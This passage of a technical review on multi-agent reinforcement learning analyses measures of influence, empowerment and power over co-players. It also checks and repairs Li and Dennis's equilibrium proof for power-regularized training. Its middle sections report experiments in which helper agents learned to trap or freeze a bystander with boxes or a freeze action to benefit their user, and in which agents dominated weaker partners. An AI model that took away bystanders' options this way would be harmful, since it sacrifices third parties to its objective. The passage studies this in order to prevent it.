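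Other recent methods focus on influencing the environment. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the team's influence on a few key parts of the state. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent for how much it changes the parts of the environment that respond directly to its actions, relative to the average change under its policy.

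### Reducing influence selectively

A penalty on all influence would remove the apple signals along with any threats, but it could also fail to penalize the threats. In Jaques and colleagues' formula, the average in step 3 depends on how often k takes each action. If k always walks to the loading bay, j's averaged probabilities equal its actual ones, and k's measured influence is zero even though j follows it 90% of the time. A co-player that threatened j at every step would likewise have no measured influence, and an agent could avoid the penalty by becoming completely predictable. Giving k's possible actions equal weight, as Du and colleagues do, would solve this problem and bring k's measured influence back to 0.53 bits.

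Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, came closer to a penalty, because they wanted to stop teams from settling on mediocre cooperation. In their example, two agents can rescue one of three animals. They receive 11 points if both go to animal A, 7 if both go to B, and 5 if both go to C, but they lose 30 if one goes to A and the other to B. Once both have learned to go to B, neither can switch to A alone without that loss. Rewarding correlated behaviour makes this worse, because agents that always meet at B are as well coordinated as agents that always meet at A. Two earlier methods that rewarded correlation were more likely than PMIC to get stuck in this way.

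PMIC keeps two collections of past episodes, one good and one poor. An episode joins the good collection if its return is higher than both the recent average and the lowest return already in that collection, and otherwise it joins the poor one. One neural network learns to estimate mutual information from the good episodes, and another learns from the poor ones. The training reward adds a multiple of the first estimate and subtracts a multiple of the second, which encourages the team to act as it did in the good episodes rather than the poor ones.

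The method outperformed its rivals in simulated navigation and pursuit, robot control and the video game StarCraft II, with five or ten random seeds per task. Both terms together worked better than either alone. To test the penalty separately, Li and colleagues took a team that had settled on a lower-value rescue and began penalizing mutual information after 2 million time steps. The team's return gradually rose above that of a team without the penalty. The weights needed tuning for each task, and too large a weight on either term reduced performance.

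PMIC measures mutual information between the environment's overall state and the team's joint action, so it doesn't specifically penalize one agent's influence over another. This mutual information can be high even if every agent responds only to the environment and ignores its teammates. Jaques and colleagues mention a related approach by DJ Strouse and others, who trained agents to signal or hide their goals by raising or lowering the mutual information between an agent's goal and its actions. Hiding a goal limits what others can learn from an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't stop the agent from influencing their actions.

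PMIC also judges episodes by the team's return, and Li and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a shared reward. If agents had separate rewards and the designer added them up, PMIC could store an episode in which one agent coerced the others into productive work among the good ones, and would reinforce the coercion. To penalize coercion, the designer would have to sort episodes by what happened to the influenced agents.

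## Influence on another agent's options

A co-player can remove an option that the ego agent would not have chosen, without changing the agent's behavior or reducing its reward. To detect this, a measure has to cover what the agent could do as well as what it does. The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

### What an agent could do and what it does

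Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next few actions and the state that follows them:

> empowerment(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, S′ is the state at the end of it, and p ranges over every way the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, the result is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. For an agent that can reach four squares in a locked storeroom, the result is 2 bits. If a key lets it reach 16 squares in the same time, the result is 4 bits. The formula contains no reward, so a square counts the same whether or not it holds a prize.

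Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the agent's actual policy. Suppose two doors lead to two different rooms. An agent that uses each door half the time has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. This falls to 0.47 bits if it uses one door 90% of the time, and to zero if it always uses the same door, even though the other door is still open. Influence on actions has the same weakness, since a fully predictable co-player has no measured influence. This is a serious fault in a measure of lost options, because an agent with settled habits would, by that measure, have nothing to lose.

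The simulated people in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised) follow a fixed shortest-path planner, so their effective empowerment under their own policies would be at or near zero throughout. The estimation procedure in the appendix avoids this problem by ignoring those policies. For each first action a person could take, the program simulates many short futures in which the person takes that action and everyone then moves at random. It records where the person ends up and calculates how much information the first action gives about the final position. The estimate therefore still counts the other routes available to a person who always takes the same one.

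An estimate based on random actions is a lower bound on maximum empowerment, since choosing at random is one of the distributions that the maximum covers. The first version of the paper describes it as a lower bound on effective empowerment, which can't be right for a predictable agent, whose effective empowerment is zero. The procedure in the appendix also undervalues distant options, because only the first action is deliberate. Even if a person could walk straight to a door six squares away, the door adds little to the estimate because few random walks reach it.

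### Disempowerment and the choice of reference

Yang and colleagues study an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, while another person, the bystander, acts in the same space. They define the bystander's disempowerment by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

> disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's expected empowerment, summed over time. A positive result means the bystander has fewer options with the trained assistant than with the reference.

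Whether an assistant counts as empowering or disempowering a bystander can depend on the assistant it is compared with. Suppose the bystander accumulates 50 bits in an episode with an assistant that does nothing, 45 with the trained assistant, and 40 with one that pushes boxes at random. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander by 5 bits compared with the idle one and empowers it by 5 compared with the random one. Charts in the paper's first version use a random assistant for comparison, which is a lenient standard wherever random pushing tends to block people.

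Using a reference policy lets the measure capture harm that is already under way. A co-player that is taking everything it can has no power in Li and Dennis's sense, but it would count as disempowering relative to a reference policy that takes nothing. However, disempowerment misses harm that an assistant could do but doesn't, so an assistant that holds the bystander's only key and always opens the door on request scores zero.

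The paper also contains a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. It concerns trade-off actions, which, compared with an alternative in the same state, raise the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B.

1. Let η be how much more often, in total, the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant does. The bystander's loss from them is then at least η × δ_B.
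2. Everything else the trained assistant does differently might benefit the bystander. Assume that this benefit is at most ε.
3. If η × δ_B is greater than ε, the losses outweigh the gains, and the assistant disempowers the bystander.

For instance, if an assistant makes four extra trade-offs per episode and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each, the total loss is at least 2 bits. If the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, it ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. A special case covers bottlenecks, where the assistant closes a passage and the bystander can then reach only some of the places it could reach before.

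The theorem is correct but follows almost directly from its assumptions that the assistant makes trade-offs often and that other benefits are small. These are the two things one would want to predict. The user's gain δ_U does not appear in the final inequality. It only gives a reason to expect that an assistant trained to empower the user will make these trade-offs, and experiments would have to show whether it makes them often enough.

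### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, in some versions after collecting a key. Their rewards are independent, and they can stand on the same goal square, so both can succeed. They cannot move boxes or pass through each other. Depending on the setting, the assistant is a robot that can push adjacent boxes, a robot that can also pull them, or a disembodied program that can move any box. In one setting, the program can also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

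The first version of the paper used four hand-designed grids. In one, the user starts in a corner and the bystander has to exit through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push a box into the hallway and leave it there. It could have pulled the box back, and the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing anything. The result was the same when Yang and colleagues replaced empowerment with three simpler measures of the user's options, such as the number of squares the user could reach. In another grid, where the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

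The revised version reports a broader test on 5×5 grids, with 100 layouts in each of four conditions and two objectives for the assistant. One objective is the user's empowerment. The other is a stand-in for goal inference, in which an assistant works out what the user wants and helps achieve it. The assistant's observations include the user's goal, so it cannot guess wrong. The share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander ranged from 27% to 96%.

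Both extremes come from the condition in which the assistant could freeze the bystander. The rate was 96% under goal inference and 27% under empowerment maximization, probably because freezing is more useful under goal inference. That objective rewards getting the user to one particular square, which is easier when the bystander stays off the user's path, and two people often get in each other's way in a 5×5 grid. Freezing solves this at once without sacrificing anything else the objective rewards. Under the empowerment objective, freezing helps less because a motionless bystander is still an obstacle, and the user can reach roughly the same squares whether the bystander stands still or wanders. Moving a box that traps the user opens up far more squares, and the assistant can't do that in the same time step as freezing.

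This explanation implies that the layout matters, and one earlier result fits it. In the hand-designed grid with the freeze action, the assistant that maximized the user's empowerment froze the bystander more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose along with the number of freezes.

The 96% figure is also evidence against trying to fix the problem by telling the assistant exactly what the user wants. An assistant with a precise goal has a stronger reason to remove anyone who could keep the user from reaching it.

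The percentages depend on how the layouts were generated, and they don't estimate how often assistants would disempower people in homes or hospitals. The program that generates random layouts starts the user where boxes can block it, puts boxes around it, and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore has to move boxes to be useful, and the bystander starts with many options to lose. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment needs a bottleneck and does not occur in every layout.

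### Putting the bystander in the objective

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues report results for an assistant trained to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They had expected this objective to solve only part of the problem.

They tested it on 110 variants of the grid with pushing and pulling, changing the positions of the key and the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from blocking the way with the box. In 52% of those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment over the course of training, and it made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward than under the original objective, and the user earned significantly less.

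All 110 variants share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are closer to one experiment repeated with different tasks than to 110 separate tests. The joint objective worked well in that grid, but it might do better or worse with a differently shaped bottleneck. It is also hard to judge how much the user loses, because a significance test shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. In the one layout the appendix shows in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

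Maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment does not protect the bystander from losses. If it finds no better option, the assistant will take 1 bit from the bystander to give the user 2, because this raises the total by 1. To ensure that nobody ends up worse off than under the reference, the designer needs a floor on the bystander's empowerment, for the same reason that a weighted penalty on power cannot guarantee a ceiling. Both the sum and the floor require the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

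### Empowerment as a reason to help, hinder or dominate

The idea of building one agent's behaviour on another's empowerment came from video games. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) used it to create a companion that supports a player without game-specific instructions. The companion was motivated to stay alive, help the player and preserve the player's empowerment, according to *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, a European Commission research summary published by CORDIS. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed a similar basis for robots that protect the people they work with.

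*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turns the companion into an enemy by reversing the sign on the player's empowerment, so that the character chooses actions that raise its own empowerment and lower the player's. In a dungeon game, these enemies adapted to new levels and new abilities without any change to the rule for choosing actions. The study was qualitative and exploratory, so it shows that an agent can use empowerment to obstruct someone, but not how reliably.

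Later work by van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, added empowerment to the task reward of cooperative teams and tested two versions. Transfer empowerment is the most that one agent's action could reveal about another's next action. It does not depend on what the first agent usually does, so in the earlier loading bay example, k's transfer empowerment over j stays at 0.53 bits even if k goes there every day. Joint empowerment is how much all the agents' actions together can affect the next state. Yang and colleagues credit van der Heiden and colleagues with the joint objective, but that objective is a sum of two individual empowerments, which is a different quantity from joint empowerment.

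Joint empowerment cut collisions from 53% to 13% and raised the success rate from 81% to 96% in a task where three agents had to reach three different landmarks. The baseline for this comparison was MADDPG, a standard algorithm for training several agents. Agents that nearly collide have little room to manoeuvre, so the extra reward encouraged them to keep apart. Transfer empowerment helped less in that task. In a harder task, where a listener had to avoid obstacles that only the speaker could see, transfer empowerment raised the listener's success rate from 41% to 61%.

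The benefit depends on the difficulty of the task. In a follow-up, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) found that transfer empowerment made the listener worse at a simple task, where its average distance from the target rose from 0.22 to 0.41. On the hardest task, the distance fell from 0.52 to 0.44 and the listener hit obstacles less than half as often. Their learning curves average only three training runs. They also report that the speaker gained nearly perfect control over the listener's movements. This is useful in a team with a shared reward, the only kind they tested, but it would be dangerous if the speaker's reward differed from the listener's.

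Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when agents have no task reward and each maximizes its own empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, notes that maximizing each agent's empowerment separately does not automatically maximize the group's. Agents can score well by exchanging random messages that accomplish nothing. The agenda suggests, by analogy with biology, that self-empowerment might lead to competition, domination or cooperation.

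*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* provides some evidence from simulation. In its first experiment, an elastic tendon links the tips of two pendulums. Each agent turns its own pendulum, and its empowerment is its capacity to control that pendulum's angle, with the other agent's actions treated as noise. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold itself upright and use the tendon to restrain the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a weak partner. Their cooperation therefore depended on the balance of strength and would be at risk if that balance changed.

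The researchers then made one agent maximize the other's empowerment. The helped agent could now get upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone. In a similar test with a simulated flock of 100, every other agent worked to empower a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the direction of the others, which lined up and lost their freedom to choose a direction. As in Disempower-Grid, optimizing for only one agent's options reduced the options of the rest. When every agent in a flock of 125 pursued its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Its members kept more control over their headings than in an ordinary flock, where all end up flying the same way.

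### A locked door

Suppose agent i has to leave a corridor through door A or door B. The doors lead to different rooms, each with a reward of 10. Before i moves, co-player j can either lock A, which removes it from i's choices, or do nothing. Agent i's policy is to use B, and j's policy is to do nothing.

| Measure | If j does nothing | If j locks A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward i receives | 10 | 10 |
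| Action i takes | Uses B | Uses B |
| Empowerment of i | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Effective empowerment of i under its own policy | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The lock reduces i's empowerment by one bit, and no other row changes. j has no power over i, because even j's worst action doesn't reduce i's reward. j also has no influence on i's action, because i uses B in both cases. If i had preferred A, it would have switched to B, so j would have influenced its action but still had no power over it.

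The size of the loss depends on what counts as an outcome. If i could also stay in the corridor, it would have three outcomes before the lock and two after, so its empowerment would fall from 1.58 bits to 1 bit.

Whether i has lost anything worth protecting depends on its possible goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a score based on a list of goals a person might have. The score takes the person's chance of achieving each goal, applies an exponent that can favour reliable success, adds up the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. If the goals are "enter room A" and "enter room B", the lock lowers i's score from 1 to 0, just as it lowers empowerment. If the only goal is to collect a reward of 10, the score is 0 before and after the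 lock, because i is certain to achieve that goal whether it has two routes or one.

Measuring a person's options against a list of goals also excludes worthless options, which empowerment includes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with a great many useless controls to one that lets the person achieve every goal on the list. But somebody has to write the list, and an option that matters only for a goal nobody thought of gets no protection.

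Power can also measure a loss that empowerment does not. If j could empty both rooms with a single action, i would still have two doors to choose from and its full bit of empowerment, but i would lose 10 in reward, so j's power over i would be 10.

The two measures can also change at different times in response to the same danger. Suppose j can lock one door per time step, the locks are permanent, and i is still several steps away. With both doors open, j's power is zero, because a single lock doesn't reduce i's reward. Once A is locked, a second lock would eliminate i's whole reward, so j's power rises to 10. i's empowerment falls one lock earlier, so a penalty on j for reducing i's options would discourage the first lock, when i can still get out whatever j does next.

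## The regularized objective and whether an equilibrium exists

Li and Dennis use only one of these measures, power over reward, in a training objective. They claim that agents with this objective have an equilibrium for any penalty weight, but this holds only under a weaker definition of equilibrium than the one they give.

### Task return minus a price on power

The score of agent i, starting from state s, is

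> Uᵢ(π | s) = (task return from s) − λ × (sum of power over i at every step from s onwards)

In a one-step game the sum has a single term. Let G be the ego agent's return when the co-player follows its policy, and W its return when the co-player takes the most harmful action. Power is G − W, so the score is

> G − λ(G − W) = (1 − λ)G + λW

For λ between 0 and 1, the regularized objective equals the expected return of an agent whose co-player attacks with probability λ and otherwise follows its policy. At λ = 1, only the worst case counts, so the agent plays maximin. Above 1, the ordinary return has a negative weight, so the agent can raise the objective by lowering its ordinary return.

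In the smaller Attack-Defense game, X earns 3 normally and 0 under attack, while Y always earns 2. X therefore scores 3 − 3λ, so the agent switches from X to Y at λ = 1/3.

The larger version has more steps. Its best action changes at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 2/3 and 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Best action | Its score | Power the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | 3 − 5λ | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | B | 2.5 − 2.5λ | 2.5 |
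| 0.4 to 2/3 | C | 2 − 1.25λ | 1.25 |
| 2/3 to 1 | D | 1.5 − 0.5λ | 0.5 |
| Above 1 | E | 1 | 0 |

Each action from A to E is best for some value of λ, unlike the two pairs in the factory, which no value of λ selects. Moving from A to B loses 0.2 units of return per unit of power removed, and the later moves lose 0.4, 0.67 and 1. Because this loss rises with each move, increasing λ selects the actions one after another. In the factory, moving from the line to the pairs loses about 0.42 items per unit of power removed, but moving from the pairs to solo work loses only 0.33, so any λ high enough to justify the first move also justifies the second.

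### Why the penalty has to apply in every state

Li and Dennis require each agent to optimize its score from every state, including states the agents would never reach if they all followed their policies. They show that optimizing the score from the initial state alone, though simpler, produces agents that trust their co-players more after a failure than before it.

Suppose λ is high enough that the factory's agents work alone, and one of them then jams a machine. Normal play never reaches the state after the jam, so power in that state doesn't count toward the score computed from the initial state. The post-jam state affects that score only through the worst case. The more the team produces after a jam, the less harm a jam does, so the less power each agent has at the start. To improve the initial score, the agents should therefore produce as much as possible after the jam by forming an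 assembly line.

Under this objective, in effect, no agent deviates twice, so an agent that has just failed is treated as safe. But a worn part that has failed once may well fail again, and an intruder who has taken over an agent may keep control of it. If the agents also optimize their scores from the state after the jam, power in that state lowers the score for using the assembly line, and they keep working alone.

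### The equilibrium Li and Dennis define

Li and Dennis call a policy a power regularized best response if, in every state, no other policy gives the agent a higher score from that state onwards. A power regularizing equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a power regularized best response to the others. They prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium for any λ.

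Without an equilibrium, training would have nothing to converge to. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. Li and Dennis point out that this theorem doesn't apply directly to power-regularized agents. In an ordinary game, each combination of actions has a fixed payoff, and the payoff of a random choice is the average over those combinations. Power depends on the policy itself, so the penalty on a random choice is not such an average.

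For example, suppose the ego agent can leave its tools in a left or a right storeroom. The tools are worth 10 in either. The co-player normally does nothing, but could empty one of the rooms without knowing which one the agent has chosen. If the agent always uses the same room, whether left or right, the co-player could destroy all 10, and at λ = 0.4 the agent scores 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6. If the agent tosses a coin to choose, emptying either room destroys only 5 on average, and the agent scores 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 8. In an ordinary game, a mixture of two options worth 6 each would also be worth 6.

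One step in Nash's proof fails in the example. The proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any single action that would do better than the player's current strategy. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged. At that combination, no single action improves on a player's strategy, and no mixture of actions can either, because a mixture's payoff is the average of its actions' payoffs. But in the example, if the ego agent always uses the left room, the rule changes nothing, because always using the right room is no better. Choosing the room by coin toss is better, so the unchanged combination is not an equilibrium.

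### The adversarial game

To get around this, Li and Dennis construct an ordinary game in which power appears as the expected damage from occasional attacks. They call it the p-adversarial game at s.

1. The game starts in state s. With probability p, it will include an attack.
2. A random draw selects one agent as the ego agent, the only one to receive a reward. If there will be an attack, another draw selects the time step at which it happens, with every step equally likely.
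3. At that step, an extra player whose aim is to minimize the ego agent's return controls one of the co-players. Afterwards, the co-player goes back to its own policy.

The attackers are players with their own payoffs, and all payoffs are ordinary averages over outcomes. Li and Dennis argue that when p = λ, each policy's payoff in this game equals its value under the regularized objective in the original game. An equilibrium of the adversarial game would then also be a power regularizing equilibrium. The construction also suggests training agents by occasionally attacking them, which their SBPR algorithm does.

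The argument has two faults. The calculations that show them and the repair that follows come from a check of the proof, not from Li and Dennis's paper.

### One attack is not an attack at every step

Suppose a game lasts ten steps, the ego agent's normal return is 100, and the co-player could reduce it by 20 at any step. In the adversarial game with p = 0.5, an attack reduces the return by 20 in half of all episodes, so the expected return is 90. The regularized objective sums power over the ten steps, which gives 200, so at λ = 0.5 its value is 100 − 0.5 × 200 = 0. The two values are equal only if λ is 0.05, a tenth of p.

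The same calculation works in general. With T steps and no discounting, each step has a probability of p/T of containing the attack, and an attack at a step costs the power at that step. The expected return is therefore

> task return − (p/T) × (sum of power over the T steps)

The matching penalty weight is λ = p/T, not λ = p. The two weights are equal in a one-step game, so the thresholds for the Attack-Defense games don't change.

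The proof by Li and Dennis starts with a formula for the expected return that correctly gives each step a probability λ/T of an attack, as a total probability of λ implies. The final line then weights power by λ without explaining why it no longer divides by T. It also drops a factor of 1 − λ/T from the penalties on later steps.

The correction matters because a probability cannot be larger than 1, so the adversarial game can only represent penalty weights up to 1/T, while the theorem covers any weight. Episodes in Li and Dennis's cooking experiments last 105 steps, which makes the limit about 0.0095. In one of those experiments they trained agents at λ = 0.25, which would correspond to an attack probability of about 26.

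This also changes what a given λ means. In the earlier example of a prize of 10 that a co-player could destroy at any of 20 steps, the agent gave up the prize once λ was above 0.05, which is 1/T. At this weight, the penalty equals the expected damage from one attack that is certain to happen and to destroy the prize. A higher weight makes the agent more cautious than one certain attack would justify. A designer who wants to prepare agents for one attack in every five episodes should therefore use λ = 0.2 in a one-step game but λ = 0.002 in a game with 100 steps.

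### When no policy is best from every state

The theorem still fails after the weight is corrected, because the definition requires one policy that is best from every state, and such a policy may not exist. A two-step game is enough to show this.

In the first step, only j has a choice. It can end the game, which gives both agents 10, or move them both into the smaller Attack-Defense game. Neither agent can earn more than 3 there, so j ends the game. Agent i only decides what it would do in the Attack-Defense game if j moved them there.

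At the start, that decision matters to i only because it determines how much j could reduce i's return. If i would play X there, moving into the Attack-Defense game would reduce i's return from 10 to 3, so j's power is 7. If i would play Y, the return would fall to 2, so j's power is 8. Power inside the Attack-Defense game doesn't count, because the agents never get there when they follow their policies. Once they are there, however, i has to consider that j might attack. The table shows i's scores at λ = 0.4.

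| What i does in the Attack-Defense game | Score from the start | Score once the agents are there |
|---|---|---|
| Plays X | 10 − 0.4 × 7 = 7.2 | 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Plays Y | 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 | 2 |

The best policy from the start plays X, but the best policy in the later state plays Y. The same conflict arises for any λ above 1/3, and no power regularized best response by j removes it. X would stop being the better plan from the start if j intended to attack, but j earns nothing by attacking and 2 by playing Y, so attacking cannot be part of such a best response. With λ above 1/3, this game therefore has no equilibrium of the kind Li and Dennis define.

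The game lasts two steps, so the adversarial game can represent weights up to 0.5, including the 0.4 in the table. This failure is therefore separate from the mistake over λ and p. The proof works backwards from the end of the game and finds an equilibrium in each state among policies that differ only in that state, which Li and Dennis call a local equilibrium. They then treat the result as an equilibrium among whole policies, which the definition requires.

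Both answers in the table appeared earlier, in the jammed machine example. Playing X is the trusting plan an agent makes when it considers only the initial state, and playing Y is the cautious choice that the every-state requirement was supposed to produce. The definition requires an agent to be cautious after a deviation, but also to have the best plan as judged from the initial state, which may be to trust the co-player.

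### Plans that an agent later wants to change

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It usually comes from the way people discount the future, as when somebody plans to start saving next year but changes their mind when the year comes. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes how a strategy that looks best at the start no longer looks best later. According to *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023), exponential discounting, the kind ordinarily used in reinforcement learning, avoids the problem. The power penalty causes it even without discounting.

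The best action can depend on the step from which the objective is evaluated, even in states that the agents reach. In the example with the prize of 10, suppose the ego agent decides whether to accept it only at the 20th and last step. At λ = 0.1, accepting scores 10 − 1 = 9 when evaluated from that step and refusing scores 0, so the agent accepts. When evaluated from the first step, the objective counts the power at all 20 steps, so accepting scores 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 and refusing is better.

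The formula that Li and Dennis print adds another source of inconsistency because it discounts task rewards but not power. At γ = 0.9, an agent certain to play the smaller Attack-Defense game in ten steps would plan to play Y for any λ above about 0.12. When it reached the game, it would play X unless λ was above 1/3. Discounting power by the same factor as task rewards removes this conflict but leaves the other two sources of inconsistency.

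The usual remedy is a policy that the agent would not want to change at any point, given that it will follow the policy afterwards. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) finds these policies by backward induction, which solves the last decision first and then each earlier one given the later ones. It proves that such policies exist for agents with inconsistent discounting, but adds that it isn't always clear an agent should follow one.

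A person may have little choice but to follow the policy that is best at each step. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* points out that any other strategy requires some way to commit one's later selves. An artificial agent can be committed by fixing its policy after training, so a designer could choose the plan that is best from the start. In the two-step game, that agent would trust a co-player that had just reduced its return by 7 units. In the prize example, it would turn down a prize that it was almost certain to get. Both are reasons to prefer the policy that is best at each step, but that policy has a lower score from the start, 6.8 instead of 7.2 in the two-step game and −10 instead of 0 in the prize example.

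### An equilibrium that does exist

Weakening the definition of equilibrium repairs the theorem. Under the weaker definition, each agent's choice of action in each state must be the best available, given the co-players' policies and what the agent itself will do in later states. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game for every λ ≥ 0. The proof assumes a finite number of steps, as Li and Dennis do, and lets policies depend on how many steps remain.

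Consider one state and suppose that everyone's policies for the later steps are already settled. Agent i chooses a mixed action x, which is a probability for each of its actions. Let f(x) be i's expected task return from this state, g(x) the expected sum of power over i in later states, and fₐ(x) the expected task return if the co-player takes action a. Then i's score is

> (1 − λ) f(x) − λ g(x) + λ minₐ fₐ(x)

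The first two terms are averages over i's actions, so they change linearly as i shifts probability from one action to another. The last term is the lowest of several such averages, one for each action of the co-player. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture scores at least as much as the average of its parts. In the storeroom example, the coin toss scores 8, while the two rooms it mixes score 6 each.

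The proof needs only concave payoffs, rather than the linear payoffs in Nash's theorem. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved one of the results behind a more general theorem, now named after him, Gérard Debreu and Ky Fan. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, the theorem requires each player's strategy set to be closed, bounded and convex, as the set of mixed actions is. Payoffs must be continuous in all players' strategies, and each player's payoff must be quasiconcave in its own strategy, as every concave function is. The game then has an equilibrium in those strategies.

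The theorem therefore gives an equilibrium for every state in the last step. With those equilibria fixed, it gives one for every state in the step before, and so on back to the start. In the two-step example at λ = 0.4, both agents would play Y in the Attack-Defense game, but j chooses to end play before they reach it.

The proof also works with several co-players. Averaging their power gives a sum of concave terms, which is still concave. Using the maximum instead replaces the last term with the worst outcome that any one co-player could cause. This is again a minimum of linear functions, so the guarantee still holds. A negative λ, which would reward an agent for being exposed to others, makes the last term convex, and the theorem no longer applies.

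A hard ceiling on power can also make the theorem inapplicable. If an agent's payoff collapses as soon as power passes the limit, a tiny change in a co-player's policy can cause a large jump in the payoff. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) notes that the classical theorems don't apply to games with such jumps, although equilibria often exist anyway. Its examples include firms that lose all their customers when a rival charges slightly less. A penalty that rises smoothly with power avoids this problem.

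### Why the proof goes one step at a time

Applying the theorem once to whole policies fails because scores are generally not concave in policies that cover several steps, even without a penalty. Suppose an agent earns 10 for pressing a button in both of two steps, 10 for pressing it in neither, and nothing for pressing it once. Always pressing and never pressing are both best policies, but the policy halfway between them tosses a coin at each step and earns only 5 on average. Backward induction avoids this problem because it fixes the policy at the second step before considering the first.

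Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Markov Games*, avoid this problem in another way. They study agents whose objectives are not sums of rewards over time, such as exploring widely or imitating an expert. Each agent's utility must be a concave function of its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state. The agent's best policies can still form a non-convex set, as in the button example, but that set can always be shrunk smoothly to a single point, and they show that this is enough for an equilibrium to exist. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, extend the model to utilities that depend on several agents' occupancy measures together. They report that, in this larger class of games, the same policies can be an equilibrium from every starting state.

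The two-step game shows that power regularization fits neither model, so these results can't be assumed to hold for it. The agents never enter the Attack-Defense game when they follow their policies, so i's occupancy measure is the same whether it would play X or Y there. But its score from the start is 7.2 in one case and 6.8 in the other, so the score can't be a function of the occupancy measure. A penalty on power depends on what would happen in states that the agents don't visit, which is why it is useful against unexpected behaviour.

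### Existence and finding one

Training may not find an equilibrium even if one is proven to exist. Gemp and colleagues note that computing an equilibrium of an ordinary Markov game is already PPAD-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and researchers doubt one exists. Power regularization includes ordinary Markov games as the case λ = 0, so computing an equilibrium with it can't be easier in general.

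Teams with a shared reward are usually a simpler case because every agent wants the same thing. The penalty removes some of this advantage, because each agent's score counts only the power that others have over it. Suppose two agents earn a shared reward of 5 by working together or 4 by working separately. If they work together, a deviation by agent A would reduce the team's reward by 5, and a deviation by agent B would reduce it by 1. If they work separately, neither can cause a loss, so both score 4. At λ = 0.5, working together scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for A but 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for B. A therefore prefers to work together and B prefers to work separately, even though they receive the same reward.

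In a one-step game, this disagreement doesn't prevent the agents from reaching an equilibrium. The argument for two agents uses the sum of (1 − λ) times the team's return and λ times each agent's worst-case return. When one agent changes its action, its own score and this total change by the same amount, because the other agent's worst case already assumes the most harmful action the first could take. If the agents take turns improving their scores, each improvement raises the total, so they can't cycle. In longer games, an agent's action also affects how much power each agent will face later, and these amounts can differ between agents. Changes in the total then no longer match changes in each agent's score, so the argument doesn't carry over.

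## Two training algorithms

Li and Dennis propose two ways to train agents on the penalized objective, neither of which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) attacks the ego agent at random moments during training, so that it learns from the losses. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) estimates at each step the loss an attack would have caused and subtracts a fraction of it from the reward, without disturbing the episode.

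Both algorithms use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO collects a batch of experience, compares each action's outcome with a value function's prediction, and makes the actions that did better than predicted somewhat more likely.

### SBPR: training under attack

1. At the start of an episode, the program picks an ego agent i and a co-player j.
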